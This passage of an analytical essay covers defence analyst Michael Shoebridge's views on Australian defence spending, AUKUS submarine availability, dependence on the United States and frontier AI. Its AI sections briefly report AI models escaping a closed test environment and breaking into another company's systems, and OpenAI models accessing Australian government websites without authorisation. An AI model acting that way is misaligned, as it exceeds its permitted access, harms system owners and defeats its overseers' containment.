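The fourth paper, *Funding the Defence of Australia* (Hellyer, Jennings and Shoebridge 2025), made the most expensive proposal, which was to raise defence spending from just under 2 per cent of GDP to 3 per cent by 2028–29. It estimated the extra cost at $40.9 billion over four years, compared with the government's planned increase of $5.7 billion. Over ten years, the extra cost would be $206.9 billion, compared with the government's $50.3 billion.

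Going from 2 to 3 per cent of GDP means increasing defence spending by half. The defence budget for 2024–25 was about $57 billion, so one per cent of GDP was roughly $28.5 billion, and a 3 per cent budget would have been about $85 billion in the same economy. The four-year figure looks too small for such a change, probably because the government's four-year budget period at the time ended in 2027–28, a year before the target date. If spending had risen by a quarter of a per cent of GDP each year from 2025–26, the extra money would have been about $7 billion in the first year, $14 billion in the second and $21 billion in the third, or $43 billion by 2027–28. Spending the full 3 per cent from 2028–29 would have brought the extra to about $214 billion by 2033–34. Both totals are close to the paper's, although this rough estimate ignores economic growth and the increases already planned, which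 have opposite effects.

The $40.9 billion would raise defence spending most of the way to 3 per cent. Keeping it at 3 per cent would cost more than $28 billion extra every year. Defence Connect's *IPA, SAA call for increase to Defence spending* reported that the two organisations had found $48 billion in government savings to help pay for the increase. That would cover the first four years but less than a quarter of the ten-year cost, unless the savings recurred.

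The authors admitted that there is "no simple calculus" for how much peacetime spending prevents a war. Their case for 3 per cent of GDP was partly historical, as Australia has tended to raise defence spending only once a war has begun, and then enormously, reaching 34 per cent of GDP in 1942–43. They also pointed to the rapid increases in Finland and Poland and those planned in Japan. This is a good case for spending more, but a weaker one for any particular figure. Defence Connect's *‘Money talks, bullshit walks’ assessment is correct*, whose title borrows the heading of the IPA's foreword, objected that a GDP target lets the budget drive the strategy when the strategy should drive the budget.

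It is also odd that Shoebridge and Hellyer, who both used to check equipment proposals inside Defence and now distrust the department, want to increase its funding by half. *Enhancing Australian Defence* (Hellyer, Jennings and Shoebridge 2025) acknowledges in a summary that the increase would "achieve little" without the other recommendations. These included a board of outside advisers reporting to the prime minister, an annual parliamentary inquiry into threats in the region, and much more openness about equipment projects. The IPA was also in an awkward position, because it advocates small government but was asking for a larger one. Its director, Scott Hargreaves, answered in the foreword that a state has to be able to defend itself before it can guarantee anyone's freedom.

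The government did not take up the target. Its 2024 strategy had promised 2.4 per cent by 2033–34, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Rise in global defence spending*. ANU Policy Brief's *Defence spending* puts the 2025–26 budget at $58.99 billion, or about 2.04 per cent. The Lowy Institute's *Defence spending* (2025) puts planned spending for 2026–27 at over $60 billion, still around 2 per cent by the conventional measure. Voters might have accepted more. In Lowy's 2025 poll, 51 per cent of Australians wanted higher defence spending and only 10 per cent wanted less.

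### Eight submarines, two at sea

Shoebridge grew more sceptical of AUKUS as the costs and dates became clearer. In June 2023 he still called the prime minister's visit to the British shipyard at Barrow-in-Furness "a real positive", according to the article list on Strategic Analysis Australia's site. By late 2024 he and his co-authors cited the submarines as an example of what was wrong, since Australia would wait 32 years for all eight.

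In March 2026, he and Hellyer concluded in *AUKUS submarines* (Hellyer and Shoebridge, 2026) that once the eight submarines arrived, Australia could consistently deploy two. Submarines spend much of their lives in maintenance, sometimes out of the water for years, and crews need time to train. By their account, the best navies can keep about one boat in three ready to deploy.

Australia's current Collins class diesel-electric submarines reach that level when all goes well. Two of the six are in long-term maintenance at any time, and a third is usually having shorter repairs. That leaves three available for tasks, of which two are consistently deployable. Hellyer and Shoebridge took these figures from Defence's evidence to Parliament and noted that no public data confirm them.

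The American figures are worse and much better documented. An American attack submarine deploys for about six months in every 18, but the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a Washington think tank, adds another six months for preparation, which makes it six months in every 24. Submarines also need major overhauls about every six years. The first five overhauls of the Virginia class, the type Australia is to receive first, took an average of 760 days, compared with the 450 the US Navy had planned. The Congressional Budget Office, which advises the US Congress, assumes that a Virginia makes 14 deployments in a 33-year life. At six months each, they total seven years. At this rate, an average of 1.7 out of eight boats would be on deployment, slightly fewer than Hellyer and Shoebridge's two.

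Britain, which is designing the later Australian boats, has done even worse. In October 2025 only one of the Royal Navy's six commissioned attack submarines was operational, according to the website Navy Lookout, and in July none had been at sea. A retired British admiral who used to direct the country's nuclear policy said Britain was no longer capable of managing a nuclear submarine program.

Hellyer and Shoebridge therefore took having one in four submarines deployed as a realistic best case. Australia could keep one nuclear submarine deployed once it had three, in the late 2030s. It might deploy two some of the time from around 2050, but not consistently until well into the 2050s. Australia would also be new to nuclear submarines and would be running two designs at once, with parts from the same overstretched American and British suppliers.

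The estimate is persuasive as an average, though it depends on how Australia would use the boats. American submarines make long voyages all over the world, and the authors acknowledged that the government has not said what Australia's will do. They also accepted that a navy can send out more boats in an emergency by putting off maintenance, but thought this would help only in a short war and doubted that a war with China would be short. Two months later, the Australian National Audit Office reported on Defence's management of Australia's Collins submarines, which Shoebridge called "disastrous" and a warning for AUKUS.

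John Blaxland and Kate Rosengreen have since proposed a different test in ASPI's *Undersea power* (2026). They argued that Australia should judge AUKUS by everything it builds, including people, industry and the ability to protect the seabed, and ask whether the country is better off than it would have been without the agreement. This is close to how Shoebridge described AUKUS in 2021, when he stressed the technology that was supposed to arrive before the submarines. The test is fair, but it makes the number of usable boats more important, because Blaxland and Rosengreen still regard the submarines as the centrepiece. If only two can deploy, the government has to show that the same money would not have bought more elsewhere. Both pairs of writers want the government to publish enough for outsiders to judge.

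### Relying less on the United States

Shoebridge's worry about the submarine plan was part of a larger one about relying on American weapons. His *A less needy more capable Australia*, published on 5 March 2026, gave two reasons why Australia could no longer count on getting them in a crisis. The first was the conduct of the Trump administration, which had cut off support to Ukraine in the middle of a war, cast doubt on its promise to defend NATO allies, and gone to war with Iran with little consultation. The second, which would remain under any president, was that American factories could not meet the US military's own needs in a major war, so Australia would have to wait. Without a large flow of American weapons and parts, he wrote, Australia's forces would lose the ability to fight within weeks.

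Yet Australia was planning to buy more from the United States. By Shoebridge's count, American systems accounted for around 70 per cent of the budget of Defence's 30 largest projects. He contrasted this with Canada, which had bought about the same share of its equipment from the United States but now aimed to buy 70 per cent from Canadian firms. Canada would look first to its own companies, then to partnerships between them and foreign ones, and buy abroad only if both failed. He wanted Australia to do something similar, starting with its official definition of "Australian sovereign defence industry", which he complained was so loose that it covered Lockheed Martin and even the Chinese company Huawei.

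Two weeks later, in *A lonely America experiences its unipolar moment* (2026), he named Japan, South Korea, France and Canada as the countries Australia should work with. As an example, he imagined a neutral force, perhaps led by France, escorting ships through the Persian Gulf after a ceasefire. Australia might contribute a destroyer. The United States could not take part because it was a combatant.

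The IPA papers had already made the industrial half of this argument, warning that allies would serve themselves first, but the political half is hard to reconcile with them. A year earlier, Shoebridge had put his name to recommendations for American bombers, more American fighters, thousands more Marines and a joint statement reaffirming the alliance. The March articles do not mention those proposals. Events since then could justify a change of mind, but buying B-21s would make Australia more dependent on American parts and goodwill, which he now warns against.

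ASPI defended the alliance when the government released its new National Defence Strategy on 16 April. Hughes and Bassi (2026), in *Reliance v self-sufficiency*, rejected what they called a "growing chorus" for a fundamentally independent defence policy. They argued in the article, which also appeared as The Strategist's *NDS 2026* (2026), that self-reliance was necessary but self-sufficiency was "an unaffordable illusion". This answers only part of Shoebridge's case. He wanted Australia to make the things that armed forces use up fastest, such as drones and missiles, and to stop adding to its dependence on American supplies. He had not asked it to make everything itself or to leave the alliance. The cost of his proposal is a reasonable question that he did not answer in his March articles.

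## Press commentary and writing on AI, 2025 and 2026

Shoebridge publishes most of his work through SAA, but he also writes for other outlets and gives interviews. The Lowy Institute, a foreign policy think tank in Sydney, lists six articles by him in its online magazine, The Interpreter. He has also written for The Australian, a national newspaper, and appeared on Sky News.

In September 2025, before a meeting between Donald Trump and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, Shoebridge argued in the Interpreter that Trump's attention was elsewhere and that this was "not all bad" for Australia. The Lowy Institute published another of his Interpreter articles, about Defence's bureaucracy, on 2 December.

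### Cutting Defence's senior ranks

Richard Marles and the defence industry minister, Pat Conroy, had just announced what they called the biggest reform of Defence in 50 years. They would merge the three groups that buy equipment, missiles and ships into a Defence Delivery Agency, with its own budget and a head who would report directly to ministers.

Shoebridge replied in *Want to fix Defence?*, which Defence Connect republished, that the ministers were reuniting groups that Defence had only recently separated. The missile and shipbuilding groups had left the main purchasing group in March 2021 and October 2022. In 2015 the government had abolished the Defence Materiel Organisation, the separate agency where Shoebridge once ran the patrol boat tender. Ministers promised faster projects and stronger contestability then, and again in 2025. Shoebridge doesn't mention in the article that he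 headed the division meant to provide contestability the first time.

Marles had said the same number of people would work in the new agency, so Shoebridge asked how anything would improve. He wanted to halve the number of senior officials. Defence had just under 200 senior civilians, he wrote, and about twice as many senior officials as in 1985, when it employed 30,000 more people and ran its own shipyards and munitions factories. Twenty officials earned more than the defence minister's $480,000 or so, and ten of them earned more than the prime minister.

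He suggested that the savings could pay for equipment and exercises, but they would not buy much. Removing 100 senior civilians at a generous $500,000 each would save $50 million a year, less than 0.1 per cent of the defence budget. Cutting senior military officers as well would save more, but the total would still be small. He argued more convincingly that with so many people at the top, nobody at the rank of colonel or below has real authority, and new ideas are dropped early.

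The Nightly's *Australia prepares for war by giving politicians more power than military leaders* agreed that the reform was less radical than Conroy claimed. But it also reported that people in the new agency would not depend professionally on the leaders of the armed forces, which Shoebridge did not mention. This change would give Marles more power over the budget, even if the staff stayed the same. Shoebridge was still unimpressed in July 2026, when Conroy revealed $29 billion of waste in some of Defence's big projects. In the podcast episode *Accountability is king, but no one is responsible* (2026), he and Hellyer joked that the reforms would move responsibility from the vice chief of the defence force to the vice chief of the defence force.

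### DeepSeek

In January 2025 the Chinese start-up DeepSeek attracted worldwide attention with an AI model that it said was cheaper and more efficient than its American rivals. Shoebridge told the Sky News host Peta Credlin that China was entering the AI arms race with "Chinese Communist Party policies, censorship, and direction baked in", the Geelong Advertiser reported in *China's DeepSeek Enters AI Arms Race with CCP Policies*.

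Tillett and McIlroy (2025), in the Australian Financial Review article *DeepSeek poses security risk like Huawei and TikTok, Labor warned*, reported that Shoebridge wanted Australia to ban Chinese AI as a precaution until people understood it better. He saw "a real echo of the 5G debate", which had ended in 2018 with Australia excluding Huawei from its 5G networks, but thought AI was much more intrusive and powerful. DeepSeek's progress didn't surprise him, because China had been working on AI for 10 to 15 years, since before the United States tried to restrict China's supply of chips.

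The industry minister, Ed Husic, said it was too early to decide on controls. A week later, on 4 February, the government ordered its agencies to block DeepSeek's products and remove them from all government systems and devices, according to the Department of Home Affairs' *PSPF Direction Update* (2025). Dawn's *Australia bans DeepSeek AI on govt devices* (2025) reported that the department's secretary, Stephanie Foster, said the products posed "an unacceptable level of security risk".

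The government shared his concern but did much less than he asked. Its order covered one company and left businesses and the public free to use DeepSeek. Later that month the Department of Home Affairs issued a similar order against Kaspersky, a Russian maker of security software, which suggests the government preferred to judge products one at a time.

DeepSeek's model did censor its answers; Tillett and McIlroy noted that it refused to answer questions about the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre. The other common worry, that users' data would end up with the Chinese government, depends on where the model runs. By June 2026 many American developers were using DeepSeek and other Chinese models through American cloud providers or on their own machines, according to ASPI's *US export control on Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Running a model this way keeps the data out of China,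 though it doesn't remove political bias from the model. A ban on all Chinese AI would have applied whether or not the data went to China.

### The prime minister's AI speech

Shoebridge's longest piece on AI is a reply to *AI in Australia's interests*, a speech Albanese gave at the University of Sydney in July 2026. Albanese announced a new Office of AI in his department and a set of national standards, which he hoped to bring to Parliament as legislation early in 2027. The standards would cover data centres and protect writers, artists and journalists whose work AI companies want to use for training.

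On 24 July Shoebridge called the speech "threadbare" in *Australia’s AI complacency* (2026), an article on SAA's site. He doubted that Australia could build data centres quickly without straining its water and electricity supplies. He also doubted that artists would control the price of their work, since AI companies had already taken in so much material that nobody could easily trace one person's contribution. He thought only the richest artists could afford the legal fight. Albanese had conceded part of this, saying that no country had yet got copyright right.

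### Data centres and control

Albanese argued that AI "needs our land and energy and computing power", so Australia could set the terms. Shoebridge answered that a model built in the United States or China can reach computers anywhere through an ordinary connection, without a data centre in Australia. He added that cars need Australian roads, but that doesn't mean Australia designs or builds them.

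They were partly talking about different things. Most of Albanese's terms concerned the buildings. For example, operators would have to put at least as much energy into the grid as they took out and pay for any extra water infrastructure. A government can impose such rules on anyone who wants to build in the country.

However, the rules would give Australia no say over who may use a model. The importance of this had become clear on 12 June, the month before the speech, when the US government ordered Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, to suspend foreigners' access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. ASPI reported that foreigners working inside the United States lost access too. Because the order was based on nationality, hosting the models on computers in Australia would not have preserved Australians' access.

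Data centres might still give Australia something to bargain with. The Strategist's *After Mythos, Australia should prepare to battle for access to frontier AI* named computing infrastructure and critical minerals as strengths that could make other countries need Australia. The United States Studies Centre's *Australia shouldn't try to build its own frontier AI* also recommended investing in data centres, because Australia was unlikely to catch up with American companies on frontier models, the most capable of their time. This claim is more modest than Albanese's, and Shoebridge did not address it. By September the government wanted companies to train frontier models in Australia, and its cyber chief was pressing Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Information Age's *Matter of urgency* (2026).

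### Software flaws and the security agencies

Most of Shoebridge's article is about cyber security. He wrote that AI was undercutting ASD's ability to steal other countries' secrets and protect Australia's own, because new models could find unknown flaws in almost any human-written software. He cited Mythos, which Anthropic had announced in April and held back from general release because it was so good at hacking. He also cited OpenAI's admission that week that two of its models had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into another company's systems. He concluded that even the makers of these models did not know enough to contain them.

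This article is the closest he comes to AI alignment, the field of research on getting AI systems to do what their developers intend. He writes about AI as a security analyst and does not discuss alignment research in the article or in his comments on DeepSeek. He also does not ask why OpenAI's models behaved as they did or how the company could have prevented it.

His warning about software has held up well. By early June, Mythos Preview, the first version of the model, had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's figures in Information Age's *Anthropic gives Mythos AI to Australia's cyber defenders*. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US gov systems* (2026) reported that some were in classified American government systems, though it was unclear whether anyone could have exploited them immediately. Defenders can use such a model too,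 but The Strategist's article on Mythos pointed out that repairing old software can take weeks or months, so attackers have the advantage for now.

There was also an Australian case that Shoebridge could not have known about. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised in September because its models had accessed Australian government websites without authorisation in June, during internal training and evaluation. The models had entered a Medicare data portal, but not individuals' medical records. Smalley and Greig (2026), in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*, reported Albanese's statement that officials did not hear about the breach until almost three months later. Neither Albanese nor his security agencies had been told of it when he gave his speech.

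In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses were in the mathematics itself, so they cannot be patched like programming mistakes, and the affected methods need to be replaced with newer ones. The companies planned to move their own systems to the newer methods in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than previously planned. They said the findings were not an immediate threat to the public. The statement supports Shoebridge's view that AI is overtaking established protections, although in this case the developers found the weaknesses and warned the US government before any known attack.

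### Had Canberra noticed?

Shoebridge was less fair to the government. He introduced a quotation from the speech as "everything Mr Albanese had to say" about AI in defence and national security, but left out an earlier line in which Albanese called AI "a critical – and urgent" priority for the armed forces and security agencies. The omission makes the speech look more complacent than it was, but Albanese attached no money or plan to that line, so Shoebridge's main complaint stands. He also mocked Albanese for using the term "machine learning", which he thought quaint, though it is still the ordinary name for the methods behind these models.

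He went further, wrongly suggesting that the whole Canberra bureaucracy had failed to notice what AI was doing to cyber security. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published advice on frontier models on 9 April, two days after Anthropic announced Mythos, and more at the end of the month. In June it joined its partners in the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, in warning that the most powerful AI would make cyberattacks faster and cheaper. The agencies said the danger was "months away, not years", according to The Daily Aus' *Five nations have issued a joint warning on advanced AI*. Shoebridge could fairly have asked why the prime minister sounded so much calmer than the Signals Directorate.

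The independent MP Kate Chaney also found the government slow. In June she had called its approach "pretty hands-off", in a report summarised on her *Australia gains access to powerful AI amid questions about readiness* (2026). In November, after the OpenAI breach became public, Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of AI and cyber risks. The review recommended that officials consider making companies report such incidents but did not create a duty to report them, as EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) noted.

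### REDSPICE

The government's main investment in this area is REDSPICE, a ten-year expansion of ASD that began in 2022. It costs about $10 billion and includes 1,900 new jobs and a threefold increase in offensive cyber capability (the ability to break into and disrupt other people's systems). Shoebridge thought this had been a good plan before the current wave of AI, but wrote that continuing with it now was like breeding faster horses in the age of the aircraft.

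The comparison is too harsh, because the description of REDSPICE that he quotes lists AI among the technologies the program would improve. In its *ASD Corporate Plan 2026-27*, the Australian Signals Directorate also promises to invest in "next-generation data science and AI" and work more closely with industry. An outside board advises the agency's head on REDSPICE's progress.

But the plan supports his point about continuity. The government gave REDSPICE priority again in its 2026 defence investment program, and ASD does not explain in the plan how Mythos or similar models have changed what it will buy or who it will hire. Much of that would be secret anyway. Shoebridge acknowledged that he had not been "behind the top secret cyber curtain for years". He left ASD about six years before REDSPICE began, so his judgment of the program rests on public information.

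### A "technological coup"

Shoebridge's broadest claim was that power over cyber security had passed from secretive state agencies to private companies in what he called a "technological coup". He said agencies such as ASD now looked like "customers and supplicants". He also thought American authorities were reluctant to restrain their AI companies for fear of losing the race with China.

That last point was partly true. In May Trump put off signing an order on testing AI models because he did not want to endanger America's lead, and the version he signed in June was voluntary. But ten days later his administration issued the order against Anthropic, which switched off both models worldwide because it could not reliably check users' nationality. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government lifted the restrictions at the end of June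 after Anthropic agreed to conditions, including reporting malicious activity, and that it kept the right to reimpose them. OpenAI limited the release of its new model, GPT-5.6, at the government's request.

All this happened before Shoebridge's article appeared and is hard to reconcile with a coup by companies. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, described Washington increasingly treating access to frontier models as a matter of national security. The handling of the cryptography findings in December also fits that description. The companies consulted the US government on what to disclose and when. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that the companies and the government coordinated to calm fears after a week of conflicting warnings had unsettled markets.

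The difference looks smaller from Canberra, though. ASD does depend on American companies for the best models, and the American government can overrule those companies. "Supplicant" describes Australia's position in June quite well. The Economist's *Australia locked out of Anthropic’s most advanced AI models* noted that Washington made no exception even for its Five Eyes partners. The lack of an exception was better evidence for Shoebridge's doubts about the alliance than anything in his article, which does not mention the order.

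### Adopting frontier AI

Shoebridge recommended that security agencies adopt frontier AI "at speed and scale" in partnership with its developers. The government was already working with Anthropic on software flaws by April, according to The Star's *Australia working with Anthropic over cybersecurity vulnerabilities* (2026). In early June Anthropic extended access to Mythos Preview to organisations in 15 more countries. ASD welcomed the inclusion of the Australian government, although Anthropic did not name the organisations and the home affairs minister's office gave no details.

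The American order ended the access after less than two weeks. Information Age reported in *Australia regains Anthropic's Fable AI but not Mythos* that when Washington lifted the restrictions, Anthropic restored Mythos only to certain American organisations, and that Australian agencies were still waiting in early July. So Shoebridge was wrong to imply that nothing was under way, but the partnership he wanted had already proved fragile.

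It also conflicts with his argument in March that Australia should stop becoming more dependent on American weapons. The leading AI developers are American or Chinese, and he had wanted to keep Chinese AI out of the country, so Australia would have to rely on the American ones. The United States Studies Centre thought some reliance on them was inevitable for now and urged Australia to negotiate the terms of access. The Strategist's article on Mythos recommended seeking privileged access through the alliance while investing in AI partnerships with Japan, South Korea, France, Britain and Canada. In March, Shoebridge had named four of those five countries as partners that could help make Australia less dependent on the United States. But in July he did not say what the security agencies should do if Washington cut them off again.
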